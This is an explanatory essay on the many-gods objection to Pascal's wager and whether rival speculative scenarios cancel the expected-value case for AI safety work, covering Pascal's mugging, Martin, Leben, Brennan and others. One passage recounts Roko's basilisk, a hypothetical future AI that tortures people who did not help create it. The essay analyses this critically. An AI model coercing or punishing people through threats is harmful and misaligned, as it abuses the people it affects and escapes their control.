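# The many-gods objection applied to AI risk: do rival speculative scenarios cancel the case for safety work?

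## What is the many-gods objection?

The many-gods objection is a reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that a sensible person should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Critics object that other possible gods would reward or punish differently, so the wager does not single out one god. Blaise Pascal's argument comes from the *Pensées*, a collection of his unfinished notes published after his death. The objection goes back at least to the eighteenth century. Duncan reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that the objection is decisive.

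Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and he offered a different kind of ground for belief. Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, distinguishes evidential reasons, which make a claim more probable, from beneficial reasons, which show that a person stands to gain by believing it. Pascal's argument supplies only a beneficial reason. He did not assume that people can believe at will, but he thought that an unbeliever could go to mass, take the sacraments and let belief grow from the habit. "Wagering for God" is therefore closer to taking up a religious life than to simply deciding to believe.

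### Expected value and Pascal's table

The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* illustrates the calculation. It costs one dollar to play, and the player wins three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The player therefore has a 1/2 probability of gaining two dollars and a 1/2 probability of losing one, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, or fifty cents. The expected value of refusing is zero. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected value, so one should play. If the prize were only two dollars, playing would also have an expected value of zero, and the rule wouldn't favor either choice.

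Pascal's decision has two acts and two ways the world might be:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The symbol ∞ stands for salvation, an eternity of happiness. The three f's stand for finite amounts, whose exact size doesn't matter. If God does not exist, the person who wagered for him has given up some worldly pleasures (f1) and the person who wagered against him has kept them (f3). Readers of Pascal disagree about f2. Some take it to be damnation and set it to minus infinity, which strengthens his case.

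Let p be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is (∞ × p) + f1 × (1 − p). This is infinite, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinite, and adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change that. The expected value of wagering against God is (f2 × p) + f3 × (1 − p), which is finite, so wagering for God has the higher expected value.

This calculation gives the same result for any p above zero. Pascal first treats the matter as an even bet, with a probability of 1/2, and then sees that he does not need that number, since even one in a quadrillion would be enough. The argument therefore still applies to someone who finds God's existence wildly improbable, though not to a strict atheist who sets p at exactly zero.

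### The missing columns

The table's two columns, "God exists" and "God does not exist", cover every possibility. But Pascal had the God of the Catholic Church in mind, so the second column includes both a world without any god and all the worlds in which some other god exists. The finite values he put in that column suit only the godless world. If a different god gives infinite rewards, f1 and f3 need not be finite.

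The French Enlightenment philosopher Denis Diderot wrote that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." If the God of Islam replaces the Christian God in Pascal's wager, the same calculation recommends Islam. In 1982, the philosopher J. L. Mackie added more alternatives, writing that perhaps salvation is to be found only in the Church of Rome, but perhaps only among the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or of Odin.

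Every god on Mackie's list has, or once had, real followers. *Pascal's Wager* (Cargile, 1966) showed that a critic doesn't need gods that people have worshipped. For any real number x, the critic can propose a god who likes contemplating x more than any other activity. There is one such god for 7, another for the square root of 2, and more than anyone could list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that alternative gods are easy to come up with.

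Critics argue that even the god of the square root of 2 deserves consideration, because Pascal requires only a probability above zero for his own God and says that reason can decide nothing in the matter. Anyone who grants him that probability on those grounds will find it awkward to insist on zero for every other god. Graham Oppy, in *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, adds that the objection also reflects the views of the atheists and agnostics Pascal hoped to persuade, who typically hold that they have hardly any more reason to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* accordingly describes the objection as a charge of begging the question, because a decision table with only one god assumes most of what the unbeliever doubts.

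Some of Pascal's defenders reply that the rival gods are much less likely to exist than his. Whether or not they are right, adding these gods to the decision table can damage the argument in two different ways.

### Gods who offer the same reward

Suppose that a Catholic God and a Muslim God each offer infinite happiness to their own followers and to nobody else, and that the Catholic God has a probability of 0.6 and the Muslim God 0.1. The expected value of becoming a Catholic is infinite, and so is the expected value of becoming a Muslim, because 0.1 × ∞ is no smaller than 0.6 × ∞. As in the two-dollar coin game, the best options tie, and the rule of maximizing expected value doesn't break ties. Pascal could ignore the size of p because any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, but for the same reason he can't use the size of p to choose between religions.

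The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two conditions that rival gods must meet for the objection to work. Each rival must offer an infinite reward, since any finite reward loses to an infinite one (which seems to eliminate Kali and Odin from Mackie's list). The rivals must also exclude one another, so that salvation depends on getting the details right. If every god on the list saves anyone who sincerely believes in some god or other, nobody needs to know details such as God's favourite number, and Pascal can still recommend belief in general.

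The rival need not be a god. The same notes describe hypothetical supreme pleasure machines that give people infinite happiness regardless of what they believe. If such machines have any positive probability, wagering against God also has infinite expected value. Unbelief then ties with the religions, and Pascal's argument no longer supports even the modest conclusion that one ought to pick some religion.

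### A god who punishes the wager

Martin's rival is nastier. He imagines a supernatural being, the "Perverse Master", who inflicts infinite torment after death on anyone who believes in God or in any other supernatural being, himself included, and gives infinite bliss to those who believe in none. Nothing about this being is logically impossible, so Martin gives it some positive probability. Leaving out a row for people who believe in the Perverse Master (Martin ranks that choice last, because both God and the Perverse Master would punish it infinitely), his table looks like this, with y and z as finite amounts:

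| | God exists | The Perverse Master exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | −z |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | ∞ | y |

Here the rival god punishes the act that Pascal recommends, rather than competing with God for the same bet. The expected value of believing in God is now the sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and so is the expected value of believing in neither.

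Martin takes the infinite amounts to cancel, leaving only the last column, where believing in God brings a small loss and believing in neither brings a small gain. He concludes that Pascal's own method favours unbelief. He again cancels the infinite amounts after adding another being, the Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards belief in himself and in the Perverse Master. He argues that for every being with infinite rewards and punishments, one can conceive of another whose rewards and punishments offset them.

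The ordinary rules of subtraction don't apply to infinity, though. Pascal remarks that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it, so ∞ + 1 = ∞. If ∞ − ∞ were zero, one could subtract infinity from both sides of that equation and prove that 1 = 0. Mathematicians therefore leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that an act has no expected value if a person gives positive probability to both an infinite gain and an infinite loss from it. If the infinities summed to zero, the finite column could settle the matter, as Martin wants. But because their sum is undefined, adding the finite column still gives no expected value, and the rule cannot rank belief against unbelief.

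Martin's cancelling is also odd because it ignores how probable the two beings are. Suppose that God is a million times more probable than the Perverse Master. Both products are still infinite, so Martin would still cancel them, though hardly anyone would call the two possibilities evenly balanced.

Martin considers a believer who responds by adding another being to the decision table, one whose rewards make faith the better choice again. He answers that the unbeliever can always add one more, and that over the long run everything cancels. But the believer can always add one more too, so the sequence of tables never ends, and there is no final table in which the values cancel to zero. Martin therefore has a good argument that Pascal's method fails to recommend belief in God, but a much weaker one that it recommends unbelief.

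### Pascal's mugging

A later puzzle, Pascal's mugging, replaces the infinite stakes with enormous finite ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named it in a blog post, Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people so large that writing it out would take far more material than the known universe contains. Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. When Pascal worries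 that he may be confused about infinite values, the mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite". The many-gods objection is harder to apply to finite stakes. Yudkowsky thinks that rival gods dispose of the original wager, since infinities are "featureless and blank" and one can argue that they cancel. Finite stakes have definite sizes, so opposite possibilities cancel only if their probabilities and values balance exactly. If paying the mugger is even slightly more likely to save those people than to doom them, that tiny difference, multiplied by a vast number of lives, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

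The objection comes up in debates about AI because one argument for AI safety work also multiplies an uncertain probability by an enormous stake. Safety work here means research, testing and policy meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Critics reply that other speculative possibilities could count against doing this work.

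## How is the objection turned against AI risk?

Critics of AI safety work can set rival scenarios against the AI catastrophe, meaning speculative possibilities that they offer as counterweights to it. In full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The case for giving AI safety work priority depends on a speculative possibility, an AI catastrophe, which counts heavily because its stakes are enormous.
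2. Anyone who counts one speculative possibility because of its stakes must also count others with comparable stakes.
3. Some of those others count against AI safety work. Another disaster may need the money more, the work may make an AI catastrophe more likely, or the future that the work protects may be worse than the catastrophe.
4. The evidence gives no more support to the AI catastrophe than to these rivals.
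5. Therefore the expected gains and losses cancel, and the AI catastrophe gives no reason to put safety work first.

Critics tend to state only parts of this argument, so the full version is a reconstruction. Premise 2 repeats the complaint that Pascal can't give his own God a positive probability while refusing one to every other god. Premise 4 is harder to defend because it requires evidential symmetry, meaning that the evidence supports one possibility no more than its opposite. Even if premise 4 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow for every rival in premise 3.

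### Where the rivals enter the calculation

An act makes some outcomes more probable and others less. To find its value compared with not acting, multiply each change in probability by the value of the outcome and add up the results:

value of an act = Σ Δp(o) × v(o)

Here o is an outcome, v(o) is its value, and Δp(o) is how much the act changes its probability. The formula is the expected value of acting minus the expected value of not acting. The changes in probability add up to zero, because the other outcomes gain whatever probability one outcome loses.

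Suppose only two outcomes matter, an AI catastrophe worth 0 units and survival worth one million. A safety project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and so raises the probability of survival by the same amount. The project is worth (−1/100,000 × 0) + (1/100,000 × 1,000,000) = 10 units. Whatever the starting probability of catastrophe, this value depends only on how much the project changes it, though no project can remove more risk than there is.

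A competing catastrophe is a different disaster whose prevention would draw on the same money and attention. Suppose that a pandemic project with the same budget would lower the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 2 in 100,000, and so be worth 20 units. A donor who can fund only one project should then choose the pandemic project. The safety project is still worth 10 units, though, and may be worth funding next. A high risk of pandemics would make surviving AI less valuable, since the survivors might die in a pandemic instead, but that value would fall to zero only if the pandemic were certain.

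The objection is stronger if safety work might backfire and raise the risk it is meant to lower. If the project is as likely to raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 as to lower it by that much, the expected change is zero, so the project is worth nothing. If the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of lowering it, the project is worth 2 units, but if they are 40 to 60, it is worth −2 and the donor would do better not to fund it.

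If the value is reversed, the project does prevent the catastrophe, but the future that follows is worse, perhaps a permanent tyranny in which most people would rather be dead. If that future has a value of minus one million units, the same project is worth −10. Someone who thinks the good and terrible futures are equally likely will give survival an average value of zero, so the project is again worth nothing.

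| Rival scenario | What it changes | Value of the safety project |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 |
| Competing catastrophe (a pandemic project worth 20) | The comparison with other acts | 10 |
| Backfire (as likely to raise the risk as to lower it) | The sign of the change in probability | 0 |
| Reversed value (good and terrible futures equally likely) | The ranking of the outcomes | 0 |

Expected gains and losses can therefore cancel, summing to zero, only with a backfire or with reversed value. The gods in Pascal's table differ in the same way. A Muslim God who rewards only Muslims is like a competing catastrophe, because he gives a reason to bet elsewhere. He hurts Pascal's argument only because all infinite rewards tie, whereas with finite stakes an expected value of 20 beats one of 10. Martin's Perverse Master, who tortures believers, is like a backfire.

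The writer Cory Doctorow relies on a competing catastrophe in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026). On a panel with him in Montreal, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing horrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow, who doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence, saw this as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". He is more afraid of limited liability corporations, which already exist and which he describes as artificial lifeforms that people built and then lost control of.

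Doctorow wants people to build open and auditable public technology against the corporations first, and promises to help fight the "evil god" afterwards if it still looms. He suggests that beating the corporations might leave nobody able to build what Bengio fears. None of this lowers the value of Bengio's precautions, and some of it suggests that one project could serve both ends. Doctorow also asks how anyone would know that the bet had been lost, after more than $1.4 trillion of spending. But that money went into building AI, so his question is a better challenge to the companies' investors than to Bengio.

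### A large stake is not enough

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained about careless comparisons with Pascal. He had remarked that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky answers that the wager fails because the Christian God has a tiny probability and there are equally tiny probabilities of opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the payoff is large. For example, a Muslim God might damn people for believing in the Christian one. He says that when people hear of a large payoff, they assume that the probability must be tiny and that nothing except the payoff supports the idea.

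His own examples are undiscovered laws of physics that would permit endless computation, and cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. He doesn't apply the point to AI risk in the post, but it carries over easily. To make the many-gods objection, a critic has to present an opposite possibility and show that it carries as much weight, not just object that the stakes are suspiciously large.

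Yudkowsky does consider a rival scenario for cryonics, one of reversed value in which the patient wakes up in a dystopia and is not allowed to die. He dismisses such outcomes as exotic and too improbable to counterbalance the good ones. That dismissal is a little quick because, as one commenter on the post pointed out, a less probable outcome can still weigh more if it is bad enough.

### Arguments that support the opposite act

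"Sanjay", a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, proposed a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. He calls it the Reversal/Inconsistency Test in *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* (2022). If the reasoning for an act seems to support an incompatible act equally well, Sanjay treats that reasoning as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. For example, when the mugger promises Pascal 10 quadrillion units of happiness for his money, one can imagine an "anti-mugger" who will grant 100 quadrillion if Pascal refuses. Sanjay sees no reason to favour the mugger who is actually present.

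Sanjay then applies the test to AI safety, under the heading of how some people perceive the risk. He assumes a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance that human-level AI will arrive within 200 years. He also assumes that humanity would then have less than an even chance of survival unless researchers had learned to make AI safe, and that extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives. The expected loss is then at least 10⁻¹² × 1/2 × 10²⁰ = 50 million lives, so AI safety work looks valuable even though, on these assumptions, human-level AI almost certainly won't arrive in that time. He chose the one-in-a-trillion figure for the sake of the example, and nothing in the post supports it as a forecast.

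He objects that if AI is so remote, work done now might as easily make it more dangerous as safer. Researchers could speed up the technology by accident, their early mistakes could mislead the whole field, or they could build in the moral views of 2022 and later find them flawed. He concludes that this version of the case for safety work fails the test, and stresses that the problem with the scenario is that "it's unactionable", not that it is unlikely.

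In terms of the formula, Sanjay claims that the expected change in probability is about zero because safety work could backfire. His reasoning assumes that human-level AI is very far away, so researchers have little idea what they are trying to make safe. This doubt is much weaker for researchers who can already test an advanced system. Someone who thinks human-level AI is close would need a separate reason to believe that safety work is as likely to hurt as to help.

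Commenters on the post replied that people who try to increase something usually increase it more often than they reduce it, and that even a slight advantage for the mugger over the anti-mugger would revive the problem. Sanjay answered that he could offset any advantage by giving his anti-mugger a larger payoff. One commenter observed that this proves too much. By the same method, one could invent a demon who will torture everyone on earth if somebody donates to an animal charity, make the torture as bad as necessary, and so seem to refute the case for any donation.

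Another of Sanjay's examples shows a different weakness in the test. In an imaginary country, a prophet with a perfect record of 100 predictions announces that an explosion will probably kill everybody. The inhabitants can save themselves only by all stamping the correct foot at once, but nobody knows which foot that is, and stamping the wrong one destroys the country immediately. Sanjay concludes that a campaign for the left foot fails the test, since the right foot has just as good a claim. But a commenter noticed that the inhabitants face roughly a 70 to 90 per cent chance of death if they do nothing, and stamping the left foot reduces it to 50 per cent. (Sanjay replied that he could no longer remember his reasoning.) Two opposite acts can be equally good and both be much better than doing nothing. The test misses this because it leaves out the comparison with not acting, which is what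 matters in the formula.

The philosopher Derek Leben applies similar reasoning to building AI. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), he begins with an argument against building it, because any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and AI might plausibly destroy humanity, which would be an infinite loss. The argument counts only dangers that are likely enough to be plausible. Leben mentions a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, over the fear that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He suggests that this possibility may fall below the threshold while the danger from AI lies above it.

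Leben finds the argument extremely credible until he considers a rival scenario, in which humanity dies out because it did not build a superintelligent AI and could not survive some other threat without one. If extinction by AI and extinction for lack of it are both plausible, he says, the infinite losses cancel, and the decision rests on finite benefits such as an end to poverty, disease and war. He concludes that building AI is always the better choice.

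This repeats Martin's mistake of subtracting one infinity from another. The threshold adds a further problem because it treats every danger above it as equal, however much the probabilities differ. Suppose that building AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of extinction by AI and removes one point from the chance of extinction by other causes. The total risk rises by nine points. Leben also counts an end to boredom among the benefits, but few people would accept that increase in exchange for it. He admits that the probability of Catastrophe β is an empirical question, and that his confidence that it clears the threshold is only personal.

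Leben's rival scenario also counts only against efforts to prevent advanced AI altogether, because a world without it would remain exposed to Catastrophe β. Research that makes AI safer lowers the chance of Catastrophe α without giving up whatever protection AI might provide.

### Which probability is tiny?

Ozy Brennan, a blogger who writes about effective altruism, accepts a good deal of the many-gods objection in *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager* (2026). Brennan criticizes the argument that even a one-in-a-sextillion (1 in 10²¹) chance of improving the far future matters more than anything else, because septillions (10²⁴) of people might live in it. If odds that small count, so do strange possibilities, such as that human extinction would be good because happy and virtuous intelligent crabs would evolve afterwards. This scenario is a case of reversed value, and Brennan doubts that anyone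 can say whether its probability is above or below one in a sextillion.

Brennan denies that AI risk is a case of this kind. When Brennan asked people working in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, they gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Brennan's own figure is around 1 per cent, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people often plan around probabilities of that size. The safety workers' answers are weak evidence about the true risk because, as Brennan acknowledges, people who expect a disaster are more likely to take jobs preventing one. But the answers do show that they aren't relying on a tiny probability of extinction.

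A commenter replied that critics have a different probability in mind, the tiny chance that septillions of people will ever exist. A high risk of extinction this century makes that chance even smaller, so on this view the comparison with Pascal gets better as the danger from AI grows. Another commenter on Brennan's post, who works in AI safety, said that even if the risk is substantial, the tiny number is how much a typical person can change it.

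Both replies fit the formula better than Brennan's percentages do, since the value of the work depends on the change in probability and on the value of survival, and the overall risk doesn't enter directly. The worry about a vast future concerns v(o), and the worry about a single person's influence concerns Δp(o). But the case for safety work doesn't need septillions of people. With about eight billion alive today, someone who lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation. The reply about the far future is therefore a good answer to anyone who claims that AI safety outranks every other cause by an astronomical margin, and a poor one to somebody who merely thinks the work worthwhile. (The commenter who raised it agrees that people should care about a 10 per cent chance of extinction anyway.)

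The many-gods objection is stronger against one person's influence on AI risk than against the risk itself. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, no one could plausibly claim that an invented rival scenario is just as likely. But if one researcher's work lowers the risk by only one in a billion, an equally small chance of making things worse would offset that benefit.

### The AI that punishes

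The many-gods objection works well against a different piece of speculation about AI. In July 2010, a user named Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko imagined that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make people donate now, and so bring the AI into existence sooner. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger.

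Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI, but some outside readers took it as a reason to help build one. That version closely resembles Pascal's wager, because people would make a finite sacrifice to avoid the risk of torture.

Another AI could punish everyone who helped to build Roko's. It might be a competitor that wanted the donations for itself, or it might want to discourage people from giving in to blackmail. A person deciding whether to donate has no evidence about which of these AIs, if any, will exist. Donating would avoid punishment by Roko's AI but incur it from the other, just as believing in God would please God but anger the Perverse Master.

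The symmetry depends on which rival is chosen. An AI that punished its own builders would be a weaker rival, because its threat would discourage people from building it, whereas Roko's AI gains from being feared. But commenters on LessWrong objected that even Roko's AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, because torturing people over their past decisions would waste resources and could not change the past. Some decision theories do allow an agent to carry out such a threat if another agent can predict its behaviour in enough detail. Yudkowsky answered in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even on purpose. Without a reason to expect the punishment, there is no more reason to take Roko's AI seriously than its rival.

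Most AI safety work, such as testing systems for dangerous behaviour and trying to correct it, doesn't depend on guessing whom a future machine will punish. To reverse the case for this work, a critic has to explain how the testing or correction would make a catastrophe more likely, not just imagine a machine with the opposite preferences. Sanjay tries to do this when he suggests that safety researchers might accidentally speed up the technology.

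## Which replies made for Pascal also work for AI risk?

Philosophers who defend Pascal's wager usually grant that other gods are possible and argue that his God is still the best bet. People who work on AI safety similarly have to explain why one speculative possibility deserves more weight than its rivals. But a reply that works for Pascal may not help them, or it may support the rival scenarios just as much.

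### Using probability to break ties

The philosopher George Schlesinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed an extra rule for choosing between gods who offer infinite rewards. When the expected values are all infinite, one should bet on the most probable god. If a Catholic God has a probability of 0.6 and a Muslim God 0.1, the rule favors the Catholic God.

Amanda Askell supports the same idea in *Common objections to Pascal’s wager* (2012) with a choice between two doors. Door A certainly leads to heaven, while door B has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading there and otherwise leads to annihilation. Both doors have infinite expected value, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. In *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, Jackson and Rogers add a case where the rewards differ, with one heaven that repeats a moderately happy moment forever and another that repeats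 a moment of ecstasy. Both contain infinite happiness, but the ecstatic heaven is clearly the better choice.

Jackson and Rogers turn this into a method. They add up the happiness over longer and longer finite periods, multiply by probability, and see what ratio the totals approach. If one heaven gives 1 unit a day and the other gives 100, the ratio is always 1 to 100, even though both totals grow without limit.

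They try the method on an imaginary man named Peter, who divides his belief among eight worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, universalism (the view that everyone goes to heaven) 0.2, and Islam only 0.03. Atheism is his best bet over a hundred years but his worst over 10,000, and Islam becomes the best as the period grows without limit. Universalism is much more probable than Islam, but it gives Peter no reason to choose one option over another, since he would go to heaven regardless. A worldview's weight in his decision is its probability multiplied by how much his choice would matter if it were true. Likewise, the value of AI safety work depends on how much it changes the risk.

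The tie-breaker creates two problems for Pascal. He held that adding to infinity makes it no larger, which suits his view that salvation is the best thing possible. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain that this fits badly with a reward whose value shrinks when its probability does. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the claim that nothing could be better than salvation. Pascal also can no longer claim that any probability above zero is enough, because he has to show that his God is more probable than the rivals. Jackson and Rogers accept that someone who thinks an afterlife reserved for atheists is likely enough should remain an atheist.

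AI safety work avoids both costs, because its stakes are finite and probabilities count directly. Duncan illustrates the difference with two free lottery tickets and an urn of a million marbles, of which one is white. The first ticket pays if someone draws a black marble, and the second pays if the marble is white. If the prize is infinite, the tickets have the same expected value. If it is any finite amount, the first is worth 999,999 times as much as the second, and no tie-breaking rule is needed. (Schlesinger's rule would even be harmful here, since it ignores the size of the prize.)

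If salvation has a finite value, a rival sect can always promise something worth more, a worry that Duncan takes from Hájek. Duncan replies that the number represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, and doesn't measure its value. People who work on AI safety can't use this reply, because eight billion lives is a measurement. A critic can always invent a rival scenario with more lives at stake, as Sanjay did when he gave his anti-mugger a larger payoff. The only answer is that nothing supports the larger number, so this defence helps whichever scenario has the better evidence.

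### Admitting only traditional hypotheses

Another way to defend Pascal's wager is to leave most of the other gods out of the decision table. The philosopher Jeff Jordan points out that people who bet on a coin ignore the possibility that it will land on its edge or hang in mid-air. He thinks we may likewise ignore gods that philosophers have made up, such as one who insists on purple slippers, because they lack "the backing of a living tradition". Generations of inquirers have examined the traditional religions, but not these invented gods.

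Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, doubts that this examination is worth much. A belief can survive a long time because the people who examine it have no means of finding out that it is false. Aquinas may have been as clever as Newton, but he didn't know the principle of inertia, which undermines one of his arguments for God by showing that motion doesn't need a continuing cause. Tradition also held for centuries that demons spread disease.

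Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects Jordan's restriction too, because a possibility without a tradition behind it is still possible. Some defenders reply that the wager was meant for Pascal's original readers. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, says that Pascal was addressing men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that those men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of the New World, and could easily have imagined more.

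Every decision table leaves something out. Jackson and Rogers note that we could never use decision theory if we had to include every way the world could be. But we can ignore the possibility that a coin lands on its edge mainly because so little depends on it. If someone staked a city on that outcome, leaving it out would be reckless. Dropping a possibility merely because it is odd is therefore most dangerous when the stakes are enormous.

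Pasternack would instead use formal tests to exclude some gods. The first removes trickster gods such as the Norse Loki, who might reward one worshipper and turn away another on a whim, so nobody can predict what worshipping him would bring. This seems too strict, because if Loki saves half his worshippers at random, worshipping him is a lottery, and decision theory handles lotteries well. A similar test for AI would exclude any research project that might either help or backfire, which is the kind people need to assess.

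Franklin also contrasts philosophers, who enjoy inventing gods with strange motives, with the safety engineers of nuclear power plants, who can't indulge in that. The complaint is fair, but it has little to do with tradition. An engineer who ignored every accident without a precedent would be bad at the job. Good engineers look for a mechanism, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that loses power.

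The closest thing to a tradition in AI risk is expert attention. Researchers study how AI might cause a catastrophe, and nobody studies the virtuous crabs in Brennan's example. That difference counts for something if attention follows evidence, but for very little if it follows fashion or funding, or if the field mostly attracts people who are already worried. One way to tell is to ask whether the experts could have discovered they were wrong. Theologians can't inspect the afterlife, whereas AI researchers can run a test and find that a system doesn't do what they feared. Their attention therefore deserves more weight for systems they can test than for much more capable ones that don't exist yet.

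Even at its best, this defence works only against invented rivals to AI risk. Pandemics and nuclear war have attracted experts for longer than AI has, so they pass the test of expert attention at least as easily. A scenario in which safety work backfires also passes if safety researchers themselves take it seriously.

### Preferring simpler hypotheses

When several scientific theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. William Lycan and Schlesinger apply this to gods and argue that a God who is "absolutely perfect" is the simplest candidate, because all the other traditional attributes follow from that one. If a rival god likes purple slippers, someone has to explain why slippers and why purple, and every answer makes the hypothesis more complicated and so less probable.

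Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argues that these borrowed scientific methods fail, although he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka also rejects the appeal to simplicity. Pascal needs a God who saves only believers, and perfection doesn't obviously imply such a policy.

Duncan thinks it implies the opposite. He describes a teacher who hands out Halloween candy to the whole class except for one child, whose red hair she dislikes. None of the children earned the candy, but the teacher still treats one of them unfairly. Duncan argues that a perfect God, similarly, would not deny people salvation because of an innocent belief, even if nobody deserves to be saved. If he is right, the simplest God is one of the least likely to offer Pascal's bet.

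For AI risk, the counterpart of simplicity is needing few unsupported assumptions. A scenario comes true only if all its assumptions do, so adding one can only lower its probability. Brennan's crab scenario needs several unsupported assumptions. But the support for each assumption matters more than the count. Five assumptions that each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before, have a 59 per cent chance of all being true, while two at 10 per cent each have only a 1 per cent chance.

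Counting assumptions works well against crabs and demons, but much less well against the worry that safety work could backfire in an ordinary way. An AI catastrophe requires that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system, that the system does serious harm, and that people fail to stop it. Sanjay's worry that safety research speeds up the technology shares most of these assumptions and adds that the extra speed makes a catastrophe more likely. The case for safety work adds that the research makes the systems safer. The shared assumptions lower the expected benefit and the expected harm alike, so only the added assumptions can favour one side, and neither of them is far-fetched.

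### Deliberating more than once

Paul Bartha asks what happens to people who take Pascal's advice and still have doubts. Living as believers should change their probabilities, and they then face the wager again. In Bartha's model, each round raises the probability of the gods who looked most worth choosing in the previous round, much as mathematical models of evolution make more successful types more common. Bartha argues that a set of probabilities is worth choosing only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. Some equilibria favour a particular god, which gives Pascal a partial answer to the many-gods objection.

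A simplified example with finite rewards shows the process. Suppose that two gods have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that each gives one unit of happiness to his own followers and nothing to anyone else. Betting on the first god is worth 0.6 and betting on the second is worth 0.4. Multiply each probability by the value of the bet, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

| Round | First god | Second god |
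|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The first god's probability approaches one. If both had started at exactly 0.5, neither would ever have moved.

The first god gained probability between the rounds only because he was already the better bet. Nobody had learned anything about either god. Pascal might not mind, since he wants his readers to end up believing and doesn't claim that the habit of going to mass is evidence. But safety researchers would be reasoning badly if they became more certain of a catastrophe because preventing it seemed worthwhile, and critics already suspect some of them of doing this. The model would also raise the probability of any rival scenario that started as the better bet. Researchers should revise their probabilities as they get new evidence, but they don't need Bartha's model to do that.

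### Duncan's modest objection

Duncan agrees with Pascal's defenders that probability matters, but thinks the wager fails anyway. He distinguishes two forms of the many-gods objection, both of which rely on a god who saves non-believers and annihilates believers. The ambitious form claims that this god defeats the wager if the probability that he exists is above zero. Duncan rejects it because, as the lottery tickets illustrate, a tiny chance of a prize is not as good as a large chance of it. The subtitle of his chapter, "A Defeat, Then a Resurrection", describes the objection, whose ambitious form is defeated and replaced by a modest one.

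In the modest form, salvation has an enormous finite value, H. Let c be the probability of a god who saves only Christians and s the probability of the god who saves only non-believers. Christian belief is the better bet if

c − s > f / H

where f is an ordinary finite amount that covers whatever a person gains or gives up in this life. Because H is so large, f / H is almost zero, and the question is simply whether c is greater than s.

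Scripture gives the Christian god an advantage, though Duncan considers it very weak evidence. The other god has a moral advantage. Pascal offers his wager to people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and a god who rewards them for withholding belief is a little less unjust than one who punishes them for it. Duncan thinks both gods are extremely improbable, because both hand out salvation unfairly, so any difference between their probabilities, c and s, must be minute. He concludes that nobody can responsibly say which is greater, and that the wager is therefore indeterminate.

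Askell weighs similar evidence and suspects that the long record of testimony about gods who reward belief favors belief. She also asks what evidence could give belief and unbelief exactly equal chances. Duncan can reply that he claims only that we can't tell which chance is greater, not that they are equal.

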